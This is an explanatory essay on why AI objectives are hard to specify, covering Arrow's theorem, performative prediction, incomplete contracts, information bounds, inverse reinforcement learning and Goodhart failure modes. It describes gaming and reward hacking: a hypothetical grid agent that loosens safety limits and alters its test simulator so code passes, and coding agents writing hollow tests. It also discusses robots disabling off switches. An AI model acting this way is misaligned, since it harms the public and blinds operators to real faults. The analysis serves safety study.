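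Grading options requires less information. If an odd number of people grade each option "good", "acceptable" or "poor", ranking the options by their median grade meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. Arrow acknowledged late in life that his theorem did not cover this possibility. But it depends on people using the words in the same way. If one person's "good" might be another's "acceptable", a similar impossibility result applies.

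### Values that may not fit on one scale

A dictator could avoid combining people's preferences, but might still have to combine several criteria. An official who always prefers the project that does better on two out of three criteria, such as lives saved, pain relieved and cost, can end up with a circular ranking, as the three residents did. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that Arrow's theorem does not carry over to moral values. Her reason was that a moral criterion, unlike a person, can rank the options in only one way, so the official doesn't need a method that works for every possible set of rankings.

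Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, makes a different case against single objectives. Eckersley sets Arrow's theorem aside, because its assumptions may not apply to AI systems, and relies on results by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about choices that affect how many people will exist. One of them works as follows, with 100 standing for a wonderful life and 1 for a life barely worth living:

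- World A has a million people at 100.
- World B has the same million at 101, plus a huge number of extra people at 1.
- World C has as many people as World B, all at 2.
- World D has the same number again, all at 3.

B seems no worse than A, because the original million are better off and the extra lives are worth living. C seems at least as good as B if there are enough extra people, because everyone is equally well off and almost everyone gains. D is better than C, because everyone gains. Together, these judgements imply that D is better than A. But many people are convinced that a large enough number of wonderful lives is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living, which would make A at least as good as D. No ranking is consistent with all four judgements.

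One can still write a cost function for these worlds. Adding up everyone's wellbeing puts D first, and some philosophers accept that answer. But Arrhenius proved that every complete ranking violates at least one strong moral intuition. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any of these violations into a powerful system while people disagree about which to accept, and concludes that high-stakes systems should not maximise a single objective. Learning the objective from human feedback wouldn't help if the result were still a complete ranking.

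The theorem matters less for ordinary targets than this conclusion suggests. For example, a hospital choosing between a stroke unit and a clinic is mostly choosing for people who already exist. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between goods such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, and cites some early impossibility results on fairness, but does not prove the general claim.

Eckersley proposes letting the objective leave some comparisons open, because a person may be torn between two options without thinking them equal. One test is to improve one option slightly. Suppose Tom can't decide between the stroke unit and the clinic, and someone adds £1,000 to the stroke unit's budget. If Tom had thought the two equal, the extra money would have settled the choice. If Tom is still torn, Tom didn't think them equal and didn't think either one better. A cost function can't represent this, because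 it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher. The test isn't conclusive, since Tom may not know which project is better, and a larger sum might settle the choice.

Leaving comparisons open also has limits. In a chain like the one above, at least two of the comparisons have to stay open, because if only one did, the others would determine it. Eckersley also considers a system that assigns probabilities to different complete rankings. Each ranking violates at least one of the n judgements in the chain, so at least one judgement has a 1/n or greater chance of being violated. With four worlds, that chance is at least 25%. A system with open comparisons also needs a rule for what to do when it reaches one. It could wait, ask a person or choose at random, and Eckersley considers none of these ideal.

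### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Even if everyone agreed on the trade-offs, the cost function would still have to stay right once people began reacting to it. Past data can mislead about such reactions, a problem known as the Lucas critique. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation matches what people expect, and falls by half a point for every point of inflation above that. If people have expected 2% for years, an economist would find in the record that 6% inflation goes with 3% unemployment. But if the government then keeps inflation at 6%, people come to expect it and set wages and prices to match, and unemployment returns to 5%.

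Lucas's remedy, modelling how people will react, relies on whatever stays the same when policy changes, such as their tastes and the available technology. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study a related problem in machine learning. They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that appear once people have reacted to it. Ordinary training minimises the error on data that already exist. They define the "performative risk" as the average error on the data that the model itself brings about:

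PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's error on a case Z, and E means the average.

An example from Perdomo and colleagues can be retold about a school that tells pupils their chance of passing an exam. When the school tells everyone 50%, 70% of the stronger pupils pass. A higher forecast encourages these pupils, and each point above 50 raises their pass rate by a fifth of a point. From its records, the school now forecasts 70% for them, and 74% pass. It updates the forecast to 74%, and 74.8% pass. The forecast eventually settles at 75%, where it matches the pass rate it helps produce. The researchers call this a stable point.

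Other forecasts would be more accurate than the stable ones, though. The weaker pupils mirror the stronger ones, so at the stable point the school tells them they have a 25% chance of passing, and 25% of them pass. The average squared error is smallest when the school tells the stronger pupils 83%, though 77% will pass, and the weaker ones 17%, though 23% will pass. Both forecasts are wrong, but they push pass rates further from 50%, which makes individual results easier to predict. A school that cared only about accuracy would therefore have a reason to discourage its weaker pupils.

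Whether a stable point exists depends on how sharply people react. In the school, each update is a fifth of the size of the last, so the forecasts converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining reaches a single stable point if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, γ measures how strongly the error function curves towards its minimum, and β is the limit on how fast its slope can change. A stable point can exist under weaker conditions, even if retraining never reaches it. It is enough that the data respond gradually, the error function is convex and continuous, and the model's settings are confined to a closed, bounded range.

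When people react abruptly to a forecast, there may be no stable point. Suppose drivers all use a bridge unless an app puts the chance of a jam at 50% or more, in which case they all avoid it. A high forecast then clears the bridge and a low one causes a jam, so no forecast is right, and an app that keeps updating will keep alternating between high and low forecasts.

Stability also doesn't guarantee a good result. Perdomo and colleagues show that under certain conditions every stable point lies close to the best model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that without those conditions the gap can be arbitrarily large, and in one family of examples retraining converges on the worst model available. People may also still be gaming a stable score. In Perdomo and colleagues' simulation of a lender, the model can settle down while applicants keep changing details, such as how many credit lines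 they have open, that make them look safer but don't affect whether they repay.

### Systems that change what people want

Lucas's remedy assumes that tastes stay the same when policy changes. Perdomo and colleagues' mathematics of performative prediction lets the data change but keeps the error function fixed, so there is still one standard for judging the result. A video site that learns from which films people choose changes its data when it puts a film at the top of the page and more people watch it. If years of using the site change what people enjoy, it has also changed the standard by which they would judge the site.

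Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026) calls this "performative target shift". AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values, and the paper argues that these do not define a unique, static target. Großmann separates three problems. First, people disagree about what the target should be. Second, even once they choose one, it is hard to find out what people want and what an action will lead to. For example, helping a drug company adjust a protein may be harmless today but dangerous if a new pathogen turns out to use a similar one. Third, values change over time, and AI systems may help to change them.

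The evidence for these problems is uneven. People clearly disagree, and Großmann is right that many views about gender and acceptable speech that were common decades ago are no longer common. The claim that AI is changing values rests more on plausible examples, such as the suggestion that heavy users of AI systems may become more willing to let them act independently. Großmann also accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives can be achieved under restricted conditions. The argument is therefore much stronger against a permanent objective for a whole society than against a hospital target reviewed every year.

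Rewriting the function to follow people's values wouldn't fully solve the problem. A function that uses today's values preserves today's mistakes, while one that uses whatever people value later lets a system score well by making them easier to please. Stability doesn't help to choose between these options, because almost any selection of films could be stable if people come to like whatever the video site shows them and the site shows them what they like.

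### Letting a fair process choose

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than the one correct set of values. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argue that AI should be aligned with whatever principles a fair process produces. They object that telling a system to follow its user's intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, gives too little guidance when several parties are involved and fails to justify the system's behaviour to the other people it affects.

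Großmann considers this more plausible than assuming a single correct value system, but replies that it only moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. That is true, but the move may still help. People who disagree about abortion or taxes often accept the same courts and elections, and they can repeat a process when their values change. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because a process can settle the cases that come up without ranking every possible state of society. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points to law as a model, since courts can resolve a dispute by invoking a broad constitutional principle or by applying precedent narrowly.

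However, such a process is unlikely to produce a complete cost function. One abstract of Gabriel and Keeling's argument describes a "complete set" of principles, but another, for a talk listed on OxTalks, describes only a "fuller" one. Principles also need interpreting. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites findings that in a substantial share of the comparisons people make to train AI systems, the stated principles conflict or don't favour either answer. A system that can influence what people value can also influence those who take part in the process.

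People can also disagree about a trade-off and still agree about most of the decisions that depend on it. Suppose they are asked how many extra hours of waiting by patients with minor injuries they would accept to avoid one missed stroke, and their answers range from 500 to 5,000. They would all accept a change to triage that avoids one missed stroke and adds 100 hours of waiting, and they would all reject one that adds 10,000. They would disagree only about changes that add between 500 and 5,000 hours. There is similar common ground on larger questions. Human rights, for example, have significant international support in practice and can be justified within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions (Google DeepMind, 2020).

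How much this helps depends on how many of the real choices fall in the disputed range. A badly run hospital can probably make many changes that everyone would accept. After that, more of the remaining choices will be disputed, and an algorithm that searches hard for improvements will reach that point sooner. The hospital could then leave the disputed choices to a person or a committee. If it gives the algorithm a single figure instead, such as 2,000 hours, the algorithm will count a change that requires 1,900 hours as an improvement, even though some of the people affected would reject it.

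## Estimating how much a designer would have to specify

Even if everyone a hospital serves agreed on what it should do, including every trade-off, someone would still have to convey that goal to the people or machines that carry it out. People never convey a goal in full when they hire a builder or order vegetables, yet most of these arrangements work well enough. How much a designer has to specify depends on what else fills the gaps in the instructions, and on how hard the people or machines carrying them out search for those gaps.

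### How contracts work despite their gaps

A complete contract would set out what each side must do and what it receives in every possible state of the world. Economists and lawyers have long thought that writing one is routinely impossible. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither side means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, but the seemingly complete promise omits these exceptions.

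Some gaps in a contract are oversights, since nobody can foresee everything. Others remain because a clause about an unlikely event can cost more to draft than it is likely to save. Some matters, such as whether a carer was patient, are hard to prove in court, so a clause about them would achieve little. The parties may also leave a gap deliberately, because they can renegotiate when they know more or because a judge who knows what happened will be better placed to decide. And a seller who knows that a field floods may avoid proposing a clause about floods because it would alert the buyer.

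When a dispute arises, courts read implied terms into the contract, and customs fill similar gaps without a court. Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box moved across a room, and a vase is in the way. The contract has no clause about vases, but the worker still walks round it, expecting that breaking it would mean paying for the damage, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot that is rewarded for each box and not penalised for breakages has no reason to avoid the vase.

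Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI objectives have gaps for mostly the same reasons as contracts, but lack the courts, customs and consciences that make gaps in contracts tolerable. They consider writing a community's norms into the objective as impossible as writing a complete contract, because norms depend too much on context. For example, if a worker is moving boxes of equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about a vase in the way. They want AI systems to be able to consult the surrounding norms and work out what those norms imply, as a human worker does.

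Language models have since learned much about such norms from human writing, and a current one would almost certainly know that people don't want their vases broken. This knowledge supplies part of the missing structure, but the worker also has something to lose. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the contract argument to language models and concludes that complete specification is still infeasible, partly because nobody can list every possible outcome.

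*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that whether a gap is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the actions available to the system. A robot in an empty warehouse doesn't need a rule about vases. The designer therefore needs to know how much they must specify before it is safe to let a capable system search hard for a high score.

### A lower bound in bits

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to estimate mathematically how much a designer would have to specify. In their model, the designer's true reward function r\* gives every outcome a number from −1 to 1. An outcome is a whole course of events, such as everything that happens on an electricity grid while an AI system runs its software. The designer sends the AI system a message, which the system turns into a proxy reward function r̂. The system then learns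 how the world works and chooses the plan with the highest average proxy score.

The researchers measure the message by the mutual information I(r\*; r̂), the number of bits that the proxy carries about the true reward. The message can't be shorter than this. One bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The measure treats designers as uncertain about their own preferences. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, explains that people who could write out their preferences, given enough time, don't know before they start which program would express them.

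In slightly simplified notation, Theorem 1 states that if the system's average true reward is at least V†, then

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, b)

- V† is the safety threshold. The researchers count an average true reward below it as catastrophic.
- b is a baseline for what happens when a very capable system maximises an objective unrelated to what people want. It equals the average true reward in that case plus half the standard deviation. The researchers expect it to be close to zero, because such a system would rearrange the world into something nearly worthless.
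- D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are. In bits, it equals V† log₂(V†/b) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − b)).
- p is the attainability. For each outcome, take the chance that a capable system aiming for it would succeed, averaged over the ways the world might turn out to work. The highest such chance for any outcome is p.

The threshold can't be higher than the value of the best plan someone could choose knowing nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. Such a plan is useless but fairly safe. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there. In this model, a system becomes dangerous only when it is capable enough to pursue the wrong objective effectively.

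A simple case shows why the bound holds. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, with a reward of 1, and the rest have a reward of 0. The outcomes are divided at random into a million batches, and only one batch will turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which one, so the proxy has to favour a safe outcome in every batch. For each batch, the designer needs about 4 bits to make the outcome with the highest proxy score safe half the time, or about 10 bits to make it safe every time. The total for a million batches is therefore about 4 million or 10 million bits.

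With V† = 0.5, b = 0.001 and p = one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is roughly the text of a novel. Twenty people working full time and answering a yes-or-no question every ten seconds could supply 4 million answers in about fourteen weeks. Half a megabyte might not be enough, since this is only a lower bound, but the bound itself doesn't show that the task is infeasible.

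### What makes the number astronomical

Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers. They suggest that for a coding agent, specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need to provide for millions or billions of outcomes. The table shows how the bound depends on the two inputs when V† is 0.5.

| Baseline b | Attainability p | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 1 in a million | 0.5 megabytes |
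| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 2.4 megabytes |
| 1 in a thousand | 1 in a trillion | 0.5 terabytes |
| 1 in 2^(8 trillion) | 1 in a million | 500,000 terabytes |

Making the baseline b a billion times smaller raises the bound less than fivefold, because b is inside a logarithm. The bound reaches terabytes per batch only when b is extremely small, as in the last row. Eight billion people, each answering a question every ten seconds without sleeping, would need about 160 years to supply that much information.

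Whether b is that small depends on how many details have to be right. A record of eight trillion yes-or-no details fills one terabyte. If every detail has to be right, only one record in 2^(8 trillion) is safe. If only ten have to be right, one record in 1,024 is safe, and identifying a safe one takes ten bits however long the record is. The length of an outcome's description is therefore a poor guide to how many bits it takes to identify a safe one, although they were treated as similar in the coding example. For an electricity grid, the number of details that have to be right must be well above ten, since a random arrangement of its parts would almost never work, but not every detail has to be right, since the exact wording of most log entries hardly matters.

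Attainability could easily be lower than one in a million. If a course of events includes forty coin flips that the system can't control, the system's chance of producing any particular sequence is below one in a trillion. Even at 4 bits per batch, the bound is then about half a terabyte. But this counts futures as separate outcomes even if they differ only in coin flips that nobody cares about.

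Theorem 1 has to count outcomes separately because it assumes that their rewards are independent, so a designer who rules out a blackout at 3.00 on Tuesday has given the system no information about a blackout at 3.01. Theorem 2 relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into known groups whose members all have the same true reward, and it replaces p with the chance of reaching a group. Rewards are still independent across groups, so the designer could rule out every blackout on Tuesday at once but would have to rule out Wednesday's separately.

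Marklund and colleagues doubt that grouping helps much, but they consider a special case in which each plan has one definite result and the members of a group are either all attainable or all out of reach. A group is then no easier to reach than any one member. If instead a group has a thousand members, each with its own one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the chance that at least one is attainable is nearly one in a thousand, and the half-megabyte bound falls to about 500 bytes. Grouping futures that differ only in coin flips also removes the flips from the calculation.

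Real preferences also carry over between groups, since someone who dislikes blackouts on Tuesday will dislike them on Wednesday. *CRED* (2026), a method for teaching robots what people prefer, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The robot asks a person which of two routes they prefer, and each answer narrows down the weights. With ten features and 16 bits for each weight, 20 bytes would be enough to rank every possible route. Theorem 1 doesn't cover this case, because the rewards are no longer independent. The designer still has to choose the features, and the robot will ignore any that the designer omits. Specifying most real objectives probably takes between 20 bytes and half a million terabytes, and neither theorem can show where in that range they fall without a better account of how preferences generalise. Marklund and colleagues leave that account to future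 work.

Both theorems also assume that what is attainable carries no information about what people want. The researchers' later paper on catastrophe undermines this assumption by pointing out that people have shaped the world to suit themselves, so its present state is evidence of their preferences. An unbroken vase in a tidy room suggests that someone wants it unbroken. People also evolved to suit the world, which is why they need the oxygen it already has. A system that could use such evidence would need the designer to specify less.

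Even a short message must be accurate where errors would lead to bad choices. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last makes two trains crash. An agent that agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1 is right about three-quarters of the settings and will choose the crash. The paper also proves that, in a continuous world, for every test of average accuracy that allows some error, however small, there is a catastrophic proxy that passes. The proof constructs this proxy by adding a thin spike of high value at the worst state. A proxy that includes every feature can still fail if it weights them badly. For example, a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction might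 give up satisfaction entirely.

These proofs show that bad proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues don't estimate how often training would produce one, and they call the spiked proxy "not particularly natural". The theorems of Marklund and colleagues apply to objectives that score outcomes, not to training that scores each action by how closely it imitates a person. They also assume that the system optimises its proxy fully. Theorem 3 in the same paper shows that even a very uninformative proxy can help if the system optimises it only lightly. Today's AI systems usually stop learning before release and don't explicitly maximise an objective when in use, so Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems are safe.

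### Learning the objective from people

With inverse reinforcement learning, a system watches what people do and infers the reward function that would explain it, so designers don't have to write the objective themselves. Theorem 1 still applies if the objective is fixed before the system learns about the world, because the observations then serve as the designer's message. But observation may be a much easier way to supply the bits.

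*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) improves on passive watching by turning the task into a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. The robot starts with probabilities for the possible reward functions and updates them as it learns. It tries to satisfy the person's desires without adopting them, so seeing someone make coffee leads it to fetch coffee for them rather than want coffee itself.

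In this game, the person has a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, the reward is θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips, and the robot initially considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. If the person did that here, the robot would infer that θ is above 0.5, estimate it at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot can infer that the two are about equally valuable and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.04 of reward on the first two items and gains 3.2 on the items the robot makes.

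A robot that is uncertain about people's preferences also has a reason to ask questions and accept correction. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that a robot will never disable its off switch if the person in charge is fully rational. If that person makes mistakes, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about their preferences, and even then it may not. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds that the robot must allow for people who have no settled preference between some options. By contrast, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, rewards single replies that people rate highly. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), this discourages models from asking clarifying questions. The paper tests the cooperative approach in Minecraft, where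 an assistant helps someone build a structure without knowing the design in advance.

The cooperative approach still requires a lot from the designer. In the 2016 version, the person knows the true reward function, which never changes, and the robot starts with a set of candidate functions. If the true function isn't in the set, no amount of evidence will let the robot learn it. The robot also needs a model of how people's actions relate to what they want.

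### Why behaviour alone is not enough

That model is hard to infer from observation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function and a planner that turns the reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour. Suppose Tom watches television every evening. He may like television and choose well, he may want to exercise but lack willpower, or he may even hate television and always choose the worst option. Each case has a different planner and reward but the same behaviour.

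Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits any behaviour if the planner, the process that turns rewards into actions, is strange enough. Gathering more observations doesn't help, because they already assume that the observer can predict the person's behaviour perfectly. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Given a program for a realistic planner and reward, reversing the sign of both takes very little extra code and predicts exactly the same behaviour. Assuming that people want whatever they do is also simpler than describing their biases accurately. Armstrong and Mindermann add, using an earlier theorem, that for any policy the system adopts, some reward function that fits the evidence would make its shortfall at least half as bad as the worst possible.

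Some of this depends on which programming language is used to measure simplicity, and the claim that realistic explanations are complex is a conjecture. But neither affects the main point, which is that inferring what people want from their behaviour requires assumptions about how they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". Without them, terabytes of recordings may contain little information about what people want.

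Economists face a milder version of the problem even when people choose well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices reveal only differences in value between options. To recover the rewards themselves, researchers must add restrictions, such as fixing the reward for one action in every state.

Inferring people's motives and values from their behavior can work well under suitable assumptions. People do this with one another all the time, and often agree. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports recovering people's values from their choices in social games and reliably estimating the remaining uncertainty. The games have known payoffs and limited options, which rule out many rival explanations for a choice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) replaces the usual assumption that people already act almost optimally with the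 assumption that they are learning to. That seems more realistic for a new nurse, but less so for a person with a lifelong bad habit.

Small mistakes in the inferred reward can still matter. People often pursue money for what it buys, but an observer might conclude that they want the money itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an example in which the proxy gives only a small reward for the means itself, yet an agent that maximises the proxy stays with the means and never pursues the end.

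### Many requirements and continued correction

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose replacing the single objective with many specific requirements, each with its own test situations and pass mark. The designer writes these requirements and checks whether a system trained on some of them also meets others it has never seen. In their example, a self-driving car that imitates human drivers can improve its average score on wide, easy roads while getting worse at rare hazards. With a separate requirement for hazards, better driving on easy roads can't make up for worse driving at hazards.

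Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also calculate how much checking this takes. Each requirement has a score from 0 to 1 for how badly the system violates it. To estimate the difference between the average scores on the training requirements and on the whole range to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, their simpler method needs 3,506 new requirements and 70,120 test examples, regardless of the size of the model. That is far more manageable than half a million terabytes, but the problem is easier. If one requirement in 10,000 concerns a catastrophe, there is a 70% chance that none of the 3,506 does. The test situations are also fixed in advance, whereas a strong optimiser can create new ones. They acknowledge that choosing requirements that capture people's intentions is still an open problem.

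Designers can also keep adding information while the system is in use. Marklund and colleagues suggest this as a possible remedy, since their theorems cover only objectives fixed in advance. In the case with a million batches, a designer who waits until the system has found the attainable batch needs only about ten bits to identify a safe outcome in it, instead of the 4 million bits needed to prepare for every batch. Parties to a contract gain the same advantage by planning to renegotiate.

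*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an assistant that keeps a record of its user's preferences and revises it after feedback. The record can be wrong because the assistant can't observe preferences directly, or because they have changed. For example, if the user no longer likes coffee, the assistant might serve it once before feedback corrects the record.

Feedback is less useful when the harm comes late. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and earns rewards for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It also alters the simulator that tests its code so that the code still passes. The operators see fewer outages and good test results, so they have no reason to correct the agent until a major blackout occurs.

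## Predicting how an incomplete measure will fail

Operators who wait for a blackout find out too late that their measure was incomplete. A designer can predict many failures before anyone uses a measure by asking five questions about it:

1. Regressional failure: how much do the scores depend on error, and how large can the errors get?
2. Extremal failure: will the search for high scores lead into conditions in which nobody has checked the measure?
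3. Causal failure: could the planned action raise the measure by a route that bypasses the goal?
4. Adversarial failure: who else gains from a high score, and what can they change?
5. Omitted features: what does the measure leave out, and how far could it fall?

Manheim and Garrabrant named the regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial mechanisms and noted that they often occur together. The question about omitted features comes from a separate mathematical model.

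### Luck among the top scorers

Suppose a health service scores 1,000 clinics so that it can copy the best one. The clinics' true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each score adds an independent error with the same spread. The highest score will typically be about 4.6 points above average, but the clinic that earned it will be only about 2.3 points better than average, because half of its lead is luck. If officials could see true quality, they would find a clinic about 3.2 points better than average, so choosing by the noisy score still achieves roughly 70% of the available gain.

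In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) give a formula for the real share of the lead that also covers errors related to quality. As selection gets stricter, the share approaches

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance, which is positive if better clinics tend to get errors in their favour. If a is 2, b is 1 and c is 0, two-thirds of the lead is real. If c is −0.5, so that errors tend to count against the better clinics, the share is three-quarters. The share turns negative if a + c is below zero, in which case raising the score lowers the goal. That can happen only if the errors vary more than the goal does. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) derives the same split for independent errors but labels the luck "pure gaming", which is misleading because nobody has cheated.

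A designer can estimate the share of a clinic's lead that is real by scoring every clinic twice. If the errors are independent, the correlation between the two sets of scores equals that share, so a correlation of 0.5 means half of any lead is real. The second round needs different inspectors or a different method, because a bias that favours the same clinic both times will look like quality.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this kind of failure. It is mild when the errors are normally distributed, because stricter selection still yields better clinics. But among the few top scorers, the scores are a poor guide to which clinic is best.

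### Rare, enormous errors

The result changes if some errors are enormous. Suppose true quality runs evenly from 0 to 10, and a misplaced decimal point adds 100 points to the score of one clinic in 1,000. An official who looks only at the top thousandth of scores will find the clinics with the mistake, whose average quality is 5, the same as everyone's. Choosing the highest scores among those clinics would raise average quality again, unless even rarer mistakes add 1,000 points, and still rarer ones add 10,000. Such errors have a heavy tail, meaning their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger.

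With normal errors, a very high score usually belongs to a good clinic that was also lucky, because two fairly large contributions are more likely than one gigantic one. With heavy-tailed errors, one gigantic error is the more likely explanation. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses the case where the goal and the error are independent. It proves that if the error has a heavy tail and the goal has a sufficiently lighter one, the goal's average value among cases scoring above a threshold falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises. It also proves that this average rises without limit if the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit.

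*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) turns a similar result into a rule of thumb. Selecting a top fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal. With a correlation of 0.9, the smallest fraction to keep is roughly half the candidates, and with 0.99, it is 14%. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

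The rule can be far too cautious. In one of their own calculations, the goal and the error both have heavy tails, but the error's is heavier. The rule would forbid selecting fewer than about one candidate in 256, but selection doesn't start to harm the goal until it reaches about one in four million. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, the measure works extremely well among the highest scores. This may be true for an investor looking for the rare company that will be worth a thousand times as much as the others.

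These results also assume that error is unrelated to the goal, and Kwa and colleagues give an example of what can happen otherwise. The goal follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. Candidates within one point of the average get errors with a standard deviation of 2, and everyone else gets an exact score. Nearly all the very high scores then belong to mediocre candidates with lucky errors. (Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit of the average goal among top scorers. It is actually 1, because the better of the mediocre candidates need less luck, but it still stops rising.)

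The results are worse if the worst candidates have the most extreme errors, as might happen if the worst clinics also kept the worst records. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which stricter selection makes the goal infinitely bad, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's version, each doubling of the threshold can cut the average goal to an eighth.

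So a designer should check which candidates have the largest errors found so far. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which learn from people's ratings to score a language model's replies. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. Other researchers had nevertheless found that optimizing hard against small reward models eventually lowers the quality of replies. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the replies with the largest errors also have features that people dislike.

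### Conditions in which nobody has checked the measure

An anemometer may read too low when the wind exceeds its design limit. An engineer who uses data from ordinary days to predict damage from measured wind speed will then underestimate the damage in a hurricane, and more data from ordinary days won't help. Manheim and Garrabrant use this example to illustrate extremal failure, in which the search for high values of a measure leads to a region where the measure relates differently to the goal.

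*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small numerical example, in which a language model can give three replies to a question:

| Reply | How often it appears | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy gives some credit for a misleading feature that C has a lot of. In ordinary use the proxy looks excellent, because its correlation with quality is about 0.88, but anyone who maximises it gets C, the worst reply.

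The harm depends on how hard the search is. If someone draws several replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the average quality of their choice first rises and then falls:

| Replies drawn | Average quality of the chosen reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.47 |
| No limit | 0.40 |

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in language model training. A high proxy reward correlates with real quality early on, but superficial features dominate the score once training moves beyond familiar replies.

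A designer who checks 50 ordinary replies has a 36% chance of never seeing C. A better check is to draw thousands of replies, sort them by proxy score and read the highest-scoring ones. This applies a principle in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, that a proxy needs testing under the pressures it will guide. For the A&E target, officials could visit the departments with the highest four-hour figures before telling the others to copy them.

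### Raising the number without the goal

Choosing among clinics by their patients' ratings is different from telling a clinic to raise its rating. Good care makes patients grateful, and grateful patients give high ratings, so an official who picks highly rated clinics will tend to find good care. But a clinic can also make patients grateful by offering free parking, which raises the rating without improving care. In this case, called causal failure, the official's data were correct, but the link between ratings and care broke because the clinic acted directly on gratitude, the step between them.

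An intervention can also affect a shared cause. Suppose scores on two school tests are correlated, partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, scores on both may rise, but one score will probably predict the other less well. Someone can also change the measure directly, as when a teacher alters the grades. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that causal failure doesn't require a mistake about how the system works. For example, a company's windmills will slow the wind even if the company has a perfect map of wind speeds.

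*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes AI coding agents that add tests to a program because good programs tend to have them. Careful work produces tests, but an agent can also write passing tests without doing that work. The paper classifies a similar case, in which tests run every line of a program but check nothing, as "extremal", its term for any measure that makes things worse past some point. A designer needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. Checking more extreme programs would help if the measure failed only in unfamiliar conditions, but not much if the agent can write the evidence by which people judge it.

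To test for causal failure, a designer can draw the chain of causes between the goal and the measure and mark where the planned action would affect it. A trial in a few clinics can then show whether the action changes care, if someone assesses care by a method other than the measure.

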